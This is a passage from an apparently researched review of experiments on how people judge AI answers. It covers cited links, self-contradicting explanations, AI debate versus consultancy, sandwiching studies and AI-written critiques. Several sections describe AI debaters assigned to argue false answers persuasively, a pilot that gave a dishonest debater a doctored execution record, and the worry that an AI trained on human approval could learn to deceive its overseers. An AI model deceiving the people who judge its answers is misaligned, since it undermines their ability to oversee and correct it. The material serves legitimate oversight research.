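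The best display again depends on how often the AI is right. With Theta right half the time, people answered 53% of questions correctly when they had only links and 52% when they had links and an explanation. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people kept accepting answers at the same rates, they would answer 69% correctly with only links and 74% with both. Adding an explanation to the links would help people answer more questions correctly once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, but they would still accept more of its wrong answers than with links alone.

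### Contradictions that a reader can notice

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

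ChatGPT produced these contradictions when asked to defend a wrong answer, and Kim and colleagues did not add or vary them. They concerned only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. The contradictory explanations also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer, so they could help readers correct the answer as well as doubt it. People still accepted seven in ten of these wrong answers, which suggests that many didn't notice the contradiction or didn't mind it.

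A contradiction is also much stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than consistency is that it is right. None of the twelve explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so in this small set a contradiction always meant a wrong answer. But nine of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were consistent. By Goldman's method, a consistent explanation multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1 ÷ 0.75, which raises a reader's estimate from 50% to only 57%. Contradictions can mislead, because a right answer may come with faulty reasoning, like the answer about Miami that Sun and colleagues used.

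### An earlier test of explanations against passages

Contradictions had already helped people in an early experiment with ChatGPT. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a collection of claims that people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw an explanation from ChatGPT, ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's arguments both for and against the claim, or the explanation and the paragraphs together.

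ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. Some groups never saw its verdict, so the discrimination column counts anyone who reached the same verdict as having accepted it.

| Shown with the claim | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was right | Correct judgements when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
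| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

Overall, people did about equally well with explanations (74% correct) and with paragraphs (73%), and explanations took them 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But wrong explanations left people less accurate than those who had no help at all. With only 16 people in each group, gaps of a few points mean little.

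When people who were shown only an explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself (41%). For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant said the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

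The experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used far more people and a newer model, supports two of these findings, that explanations make wrong answers more convincing and that contradictions make them less convincing. It also adds evidence that sources help even when they are links people have to open rather than paragraphs on the screen. Both experiments suggest that adding an explanation to sources makes people accept more wrong answers, although the drop from 54% to 43% in the table could be chance.

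Sources don't guarantee sound judgement either. For about one claim in five, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed, and people judged those claims less accurately. Si and colleagues also found that people who had read the paragraphs were more confident in their wrong judgements than people who had read only an explanation. People who do their own research online can also become more confident in wrong answers.

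### Whether people open the links

Most of Kim's participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and participants opened at least one link for only 26% of the answers that had them. In the think-aloud sessions, with a researcher present, the rate was 64%.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened links answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't and about 20% when there were no links. If the people who opened links would otherwise have done no better than average, their reading accounts for a little over half of the improvement in these cases. The rest came from cases in which nobody opened a page, and may be due to chance or to the links encouraging people to think harder. People who opened a page when Theta was wrong still answered incorrectly 63% of the time, even though the pages tended to contain accurate information.

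Few people opened the links in Kim's experiment, so Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Show me the evidence* that the links helped mainly because the linked sites were credible. But credibility alone should have made people accept more wrong answers, and they accepted fewer.

Warren and colleagues let people open the evidence with one click, on the same page as the AI's verdict on a claim. Early testers read the evidence so closely that some ignored the AI and judged the claim themselves. The researchers therefore changed the question for the main experiment, in which 208 non-experts chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Participants said the evidence was the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, although they used it less when they also had an explanation. These are self-reports, but they suggest that low click rates are partly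 due to the trouble of leaving the page.

### Citations that people trust without reading

An unread citation may still reassure people. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some people got citations to relevant pages, and others got ones taken at random from other participants' questions. The researchers found the relevant pages afterwards by searching Google for the answer's text, so even those were not ChatGPT's sources.

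People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues report that random citations still raised trust, but not when people checked them. When people did check, their trust averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 average for answers with no citations.

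People checked 10% of the answers with citations, where "checked" means only that they moved the mouse over the citation, which displayed the page's address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. That doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. The experiment also doesn't show what people thought after opening a page.

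In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people, representative of American adults, Google's AI-written answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. People trusted answers with links more and were more willing to share them, and invented, broken or otherwise invalid links had the same effect as valid ones. Ding's participants may have reacted to bad citations when these people did not because a link taken from someone else's question is often visibly off-topic, while an invented one can look right.

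Both experiments measured trust but not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. This omission matters because links can make a wrong answer look better supported to people in general while helping some of them discover that it is wrong. In Kim's study, when Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how well Theta justified the answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, yet fewer people accepted the answer.

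### Citations in pairwise comparisons

Ratings and votes can reward citations just for being reassuring. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two AI systems with web search. The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, as leaderboards do to correct for length and style, and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

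A language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Supporting citations (0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) had almost the same effect on votes. On the study's scale, one more unit of either would give an otherwise equal answer about 57% of the votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

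These are correlations, and answers with more irrelevant citations may have been better in ways the formula left out. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were close to the topic, but the AI's claim went slightly beyond what they contained. Most of the requests were not simple questions of fact, so voters often had good reasons besides accuracy to prefer an answer. But a developer who trained a model on such votes would reward it about as much for adding a loosely related link as for finding one that supports its claim.

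### Matching each claim to its evidence

Software can find the relevant passage for people who won't look for it themselves. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims. It then shows which claims in the answer match the papers, which have no support, and which relevant findings the answer left out.

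In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface, which showed the source text when they clicked on a sentence, for the other. None of them knew the papers well, but they had far more practice at reading research than most people.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
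| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Trust and ease of use fell significantly, but the small difference in how much of the draft people kept could be due to chance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour, and suggest that people lacked the time and energy to act on their doubts. Participants had about 20 minutes per draft and had to learn a new interface, which took around 90 seconds to answer a typical question.

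This gap is hard to interpret because the measure of reliance counts changed words, whether or not the changes were needed. Someone who checked every claim and found the draft sound would leave it alone, just like someone who checked nothing. Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement either. PaperTrail marks omitted findings in red, which could make any draft look worse, and its warnings can be wrong because a language model does the matching. A better test would be to plant errors in the drafts and count how many of them people correct.

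### Evidence that a person can verify

A feature of an answer helps a non-expert judge it only if that feature would look different in a wrong answer and the non-expert could see the difference. The text of a cited page often passes this test, and so does a contradiction between two figures in the same paragraph. The number of citations doesn't help if wrong answers have as many as right ones, and neither does a fluent explanation if the AI can explain the opposite answer just as fluently.

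Li and Aral tested a cue of this kind that carried no information. They told some people what share of users had found an answer helpful, but picked the percentage at random. High percentages still raised trust, and low ones reduced it.

A link serves as evidence only for people who open it. Kim's participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 when they didn't. The extra minute is a lot for a trivia question but very little for a medical decision. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation and using software to highlight contradictions, though they tested neither idea.

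The man with the blood thinner can open the page his assistant cites and look for the name of his drug and the advice about extractions. If the page covers a different drug, or its advice is to keep taking the pills when the assistant told him to stop, he has found a problem without knowing any pharmacology. If the page matches the assistant's answer, he still needs to know who wrote it, but he can show his dentist the page and ask.

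## Two AI systems arguing opposite answers before a human judge

Most people in Kim's experiment never opened a link to check the AI's answer. In a debate, a second AI checks the answer by arguing for the opposite one in front of a judge who doesn't know the subject. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

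### How a debate and a consultancy work

Later experiments use much of the design from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and says how likely each seems. Each of the two debaters has to defend a different answer. Both write an opening statement without seeing the other's, then take turns replying to each other and to the judge's comments. After each round, the judge can give a final probability and stop, or accept a small penalty and continue.

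The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she finally assigns to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. If she stops at 80% for one answer, she scores −0.32 when it is right and −2.32 when it is wrong. If she stays at 50%, she scores −1 either way. Over many debates, she does best by reporting exactly how sure she is.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one of the two answers, chosen by coin toss, and so argues for the wrong one half the time. The judge questions the consultant and then decides. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge gets as much text as in a debate.

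### Why a lie should be easier to expose than to keep up

Advocates of debate assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer usually has a weak point, such as a quotation taken out of context. In a consultancy, where only one AI argues, the judge has to find the weak point herself while the AI steers her away from it. Jones and colleagues found that an AI arguing alone persuaded unsure people about as well with false claims as with true ones. In a debate, the opposing AI knows as much as the liar and wins by pointing out the weak point.

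*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of someone checking an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, checking one at random finds the problem 2% of the time, and checking 20 different ones finds it 40% of the time. If an opponent has found the conflict and names it, one check is enough. Training AI systems to win debates would therefore reward claims that survive an informed attack, not just claims that sound right.

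This only works if the judge can do the check. The man with the blood thinner can't if the debaters disagree about how fast his drug leaves the body. A dishonest debater can also accuse an honest opponent of lying, and at least one of Michael's judges seems to have believed such an accusation. Some questions may lead both debaters to make arguments too complicated for any non-expert to follow.

### Stories the judges could not read

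In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates, with one or two turns for each side, did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The next experiments used longer debates, with questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Software marked any quotation that matched the story word for word.

| Who argued | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
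|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |

Judges did better with human debaters than with human consultants (p = 0.04). In consultancy, their average score was −1.24, worse than if they had said 50% at the start and stopped. The 19 people who argued and judged were mostly members of New York University's debating team, and six belonged to the research team, so they were unusually practised.

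GPT-4's debates had no such advantage over its consultancies, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges as a consultant. Judges got the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% where a human did.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) generated 16 versions of each AI debater's argument and kept the most persuasive. Human judges were then right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, against 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. This is consistent with an opponent making lies harder to keep up, although the models' training had already inclined them towards honesty.

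### Disputed claims about COVID-19

People often already have an opinion about health, whereas they had none about how the stories ended. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the US to act as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Judges first gave a verdict and a confidence rating. They then spent three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which played either one consultant or two debaters and could cite scientific sources. Judges could ask questions before giving a final verdict. Each format had 448 sessions.

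| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered it by 7 points among mainstream judges but raised it by 5 among sceptical ones. The paper's reported 15.2% improvement for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores in debate and consultancy, not a gain from debate. Among sceptical judges that gap was 4.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2), and more than half of it existed before the sessions began. The difference between the two groups was also not significant in an analysis that accounted for each person judging several claims (p = 0.13).

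Consultancy left overall accuracy almost unchanged because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In the published counts, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Judges sided with a wrong consultant in 63% of sessions. Mainstream judges did so more often (71%) than sceptical judges (53%), perhaps because people who doubt official advice also doubt an AI.

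Debate also made confidence a better guide to accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between judges' stated confidence and whether they were right. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Some reported less than 40% confidence in the answer they had just chosen from two, so they can't have been thinking in probabilities, which makes the exact values hard to interpret. But both formats used the same scale, so the scores can still be compared. Mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong became about 20 points more confident after a consultancy and 10 after a debate. Even with debate, very confident judges were right less often than they thought.

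### Scientific discoveries that few people know about

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it funded research and concluded they weren't viable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. One side argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The other cited Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976.

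Each participant judged one debate or consultancy and answered the question before and after it. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, which tested whether what they had learned would transfer.

| | Debate | Consultancy | Debate, then a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 | 89 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% | 50.6% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% | 58.4% |
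| Went from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| Went from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% | 12.4% |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 | 53 → 57 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), while consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. About a fifth of people corrected a wrong answer in both formats, so the difference came from people who began with the right one. Of the 38 who were right before the debate, 4 abandoned their answer, compared with 18 of the 41 who were right before the consultancy. Similarly, mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment went from right to wrong in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. In both experiments, debate seems to have helped largely because fewer people were talked out of a correct answer.

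The debate group's low starting point probably makes the gain look larger than it was. On a two-option question, a group that starts at 41% was probably somewhat unlucky and would tend to move back towards 50% anyway. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and gave a new answer before joining a group discussion. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a smaller but more reliable gain.

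Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain. In a rough calculation from the published counts, debate's gain exceeds consultancy's by 19 points for the original debate group (95% confidence interval 2 to 36) and by 13 points for all 324 people (−3 to 28). The consultancy group was small, and its members earned less per hour on average (£11.48 versus £16.93 for the debate group), which may have affected how hard they tried.

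Carro and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that the benefit transferred to related questions. The 58.4% in the third group was not significantly above chance. They point out that it nearly equals the 57.6% in the first group, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so transfer could be complete or quite weak.

Debate did not help AI judges consistently. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, though that drop could be chance, and from 72% to 48% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate, while human judges started with accuracy close to guessing.

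The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. They also required the debater with the false answer to stick to a sweeping false belief, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Anyone who had heard of Concorde could reject that claim, but a real AI error may be harder to spot.

### Non-programmers judging code

In all these experiments, judges could follow the arguments once they had the facts. A group at New York University tested a harder case, in which people who had never programmed had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. AI systems argued for the answers in debates or consultancies, and the judges could search the web.

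The group ran two small pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then abandoned the project. On easy problems, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for the wrong output. The researchers then switched to harder problems and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help when the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. They removed those hints and gave the dishonest side a doctored step-by-step record of the program running, so that it could build a more detailed lie. The dishonest side still made obvious mistakes, and on the harder problems the honest side also made too many.

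Judges did so well in the consultancies that the experiment could not test its main question. The AI systems weren't skilled enough at lying to show whether debate protects people from a skilled liar. The pilots are therefore not evidence against debate. Because they used systems from 2024, they also provide little evidence about how well current AI systems could defend a wrong answer. The judges visited fewer than one web page per session on average, even though a search might have helped them check a claim.

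### When the adviser picks its own answer

Debate's advantage over consultancy may come largely from how researchers set up the consultancy. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who questions an AI assistant and then decides whether to believe it is already in something like a consultancy. But ordinary assistants aren't randomly assigned an answer to defend. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, an experiment that makes it wrong half the time exaggerates the danger of listening to it alone.

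If judges responded to right and wrong consultants at the rates Rahman reports, and the consultant were right 90% of the time, they would judge correctly in 79% of consultancies, compared with 70% of debates. The two formats would do equally well if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. The figure for debate doesn't depend on how often the AI would be right on its own, because someone always argues for each answer. The calculation is crude, since the claims an AI gets wrong on its own are probably harder for people too.

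Michael and colleagues deliberately made the consultant wrong half the time. This choice gives consultancy and debate the same starting odds. It also represents a worst case, in which training on the approval of people who can't tell true from false has taught an AI to lie persuasively. The comparison is more useful to someone who worries that an AI might deceive its overseers than to the man with the blood thinner, if his assistant is usually right and its mistakes aren't deliberate.

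Assigning an AI the answer it must argue for can also make consultancy look safer than it is. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus argued poorly for the wrong answers they were assigned, so judges caught the errors. An AI that reaches a wrong answer on its own might defend it as fluently as a correct one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a fairer alternative called open consultancy, using only AI judges. A strong model solves a programming or logic problem and argues for its own solution. Their version of debate adds a second copy of the model, the critic, which reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees with it. Neither copy has to defend an answer it would reject. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem, then judges whether the solution is correct.

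In three of the five pairs of models tested, debate still beat open consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, debate made no detectable difference.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairs that improved and failed in the other two, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule. So an independent critic can be useful even when the adviser chooses its own answer. It is unknown whether this is also true for human judges, because researchers assigned the consultant's answer in all the human experiments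 described here.

### Two sides, quotations and replies

In a debate, unlike with a single answer, the judge hears a case for each side, may see evidence each side has selected, and watches the two respond to each other. Any one of these features could help without the others. The two-sided explanations in the exam experiment, for example, presented both cases but no exchange between opponents.

Quotations matter when the judge can't see the source. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a different story. The most common reason their judges chose wrongly in debates was that the honest debater argued weakly, usually because it had picked poor quotations.

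Debate's advantage seems to come from having an opponent choose part of the evidence. The amount of quoted text doesn't explain it, because debate judges in Michael's experiment with human debaters saw only about 61% as much quoted text as consultancy judges and were still more accurate. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the passage that would expose the deception, and 52% of judges' errors in consultancies involved failing to extract that evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote the missing passage.

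Debates without verified quotations appear to help less. Carro's debaters had no documents to quote, and their judges reached 58%, while Khan's reached 88%. The topics, judges and AI systems also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of quotations. Judges can also benefit when no evidence is hidden from them. Elasky's AI judges could see the whole problem and sometimes still gained from a critic.

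The evidence that replies matter is weaker. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving the judge only the solution and the critic's first objection, accuracy did not measurably change. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could comment and ask questions between rounds. The debaters answered each other in both versions, so this comparison tested only the judge's participation.

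Michael and colleagues suspect that debaters' replies to each other do help human judges. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could expose the other's lies. In 21%, the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent. These figures would be stronger evidence if compared with the same figures for debates that judges got right. Judges may also have stopped early because one side already seemed convincing. Settling the question would require an experiment that gives some people only the opening statements and others the full exchange, with the same quotations in both.

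If the result from AI judges holds for people, the man comparing two assistants in separate browser tabs doesn't need to have them argue at length. He could paste one assistant's answer into the other and ask for its most serious mistake, with a passage from a source he can open. The second assistant should be free to reply that it found no mistake, since an assistant that has to object will object to correct answers too.

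## Overseers who know the model is usually right

People who oversee a real system usually know that it gets most things right, unlike the judges in most debate experiments. They therefore expect each answer to be probably right before they check it. Since they would score well by accepting every answer, it is hard to tell whether their checking adds anything.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

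An early experiment suggested that people could add a lot. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, in which a model does better on a task than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experimenters use the experts' answers only to score the results.

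The model was an Anthropic assistant from that time. Some participants answered four-option exam questions from school, university and professional subjects. Others answered questions about a 5,000-word story under a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the whole story. Participants could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
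|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning first | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Participants described clever ways to test the assistant, such as asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting in between, to see whether the answers were consistent.

The results for people come from only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group because the design requires people who lack the relevant knowledge or skill, and those two had scored 84% and 89% without the model. Unlike real overseers, participants saw the correct answer after every question, though their accuracy hardly improved as they went along.

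### Answering when sure and deferring otherwise

A person working with a model can score higher than either would alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right, and a person knows 30% of the answers for certain and guesses the rest. Alone, she scores 47.5% (30 + 70 ÷ 4). If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the others, the pair scores 86% (30 + 0.8 × 70).

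The whole 6-point gain over the model comes from questions she knows and the model gets wrong. She knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 20% of those wrong. If she knew only 2% of the answers, she would add just 0.4 points, bringing the pair's score to 80.4%. Both figures assume that the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If it does better on the ones she knows, she adds even less.

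This rule could explain nearly all of the exam result in Bowman's experiment. People who scored 57% alone may have known 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had copied the model whenever they were unsure, they would have scored 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4%. The match may be partly luck. People probably got better answers by asking the model to reason, which would raise the score, but they and the model probably knew many of the same things, which would lower it.

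In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the rule in the transcripts. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent no messages. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues conclude that people probably answered when they knew and deferred when they didn't, and that this contributed to the good results.

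Harder questions naturally lead to longer conversations, so the transcripts don't show that questioning the model was useless. On the story questions, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy. Participants asked the model for quotations, looked them up in the text, and scored about 5 points higher than they would have by following the rule. The story task is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's answers.

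### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer themselves. The 2026 conference paper calls the first preliminary and treats the second as the main experiment. The longer version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes both in full.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on topics that included contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants said how likely each answer was, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes, then gave their probabilities again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly before the experiment, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read the model's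 arguments for both answers before the conversation.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before the conversation | 55% |
| People after the conversation, no arguments | 69% |
| People after the conversation, arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The people who saw no arguments scored significantly lower than the model, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. The 4-point difference between the two groups of people could be due to chance.

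The arguments did help when the model's original answer was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. They also made people more cautious. Without the arguments, the conversation moved people towards the model's original answer by the equivalent of going from 50% to about 83% confidence, compared with 50% to about 74% with them. This reduction did not detectably depend on whether the model was right. The arguments may therefore have worked mainly by making people accept fewer answers, as the two-sided explanations did in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues.

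Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the person found nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or probably clicked the wrong option. The other 40, about one in five of all participants, caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods would fail with a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

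### Twenty minutes of online research

The main experiment gave people much more time and internet access. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

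Half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed by one word, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the meaning of both words.

People with these suggestions got 73% of the questions right and people without them got 74%. A rough calculation from the published figures rules out a benefit of more than about one percentage point. Together, the participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and scored slightly below the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer.

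Specialists who reviewed the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those with suggestions did significantly worse than those without. The difference disappeared among the other 39, who also earned $15 for each correct answer, but that group was too small to tell whether the money was the reason.

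### More confident in wrong answers

People who did research to verify GPT-4's answer became more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research had some value.

A careful researcher can become more confident in a wrong answer on any one question, because the answer may have misleading evidence in its favour. Over many wrong answers, though, someone who weighs evidence correctly should lose confidence on average, since evidence against an answer is easier to find when the answer is wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. There were only twelve wrong answers, so the online evidence on these questions may also have been unusually misleading.

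The participants' accounts suggest a more specific mistake. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Failing to find evidence against an answer means little if you would probably have missed it. Suppose someone starts 75% sure of an answer and has a 20% chance of finding a disproof if it is wrong. If she finds none, she should be 79% sure. If she wrongly believes that her chance of finding one was 80%, she will be 94% sure.

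Kim and colleagues found that people who opened a linked page were more likely to reject a wrong answer. But in that experiment, finding one population figure could be enough to answer a question, whereas Recchia's team reworded legal and medical questions so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the text.

Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also got 73% right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few for a precise average. But the result gives no sign that seeing the AI's answer as well as doing 20 minutes of research made people more accurate than the research alone.

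### Critiques written by an AI

A model can point out mistakes directly instead of suggesting what to look up. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 with text summaries. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them.

But a critique can also lead people to reject a sound answer, or to reject a bad one for the wrong reason, in which case the same critic might mislead them next time. Researchers can test for this with *FindTheFlaws*, which collects wrong solutions from medicine, mathematics and other fields, with the errors marked by specialists.

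The best-known successor is CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in 2024. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, report that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off between catching more real flaws and inventing more false ones. Once a critic is better than the person using it, she still has to decide when to overrule a system that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues add that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they can write a correct one.

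### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

People might add more if they checked only the answers on which they were likely to beat the AI. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried this on the task of judging whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models was accurate. They built an AI rater that searches the web, ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They treated the share of usable runs that gave this verdict as the rater's confidence.

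The AI rater rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain of 1.6 points is statistically significant but slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences.

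Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the sentences that were difficult for the AI. Search results with selected quotations, but no verdict or reasoning from the AI, worked best. They raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI was right, and from 62% to 64% where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where it was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Showing people AI arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

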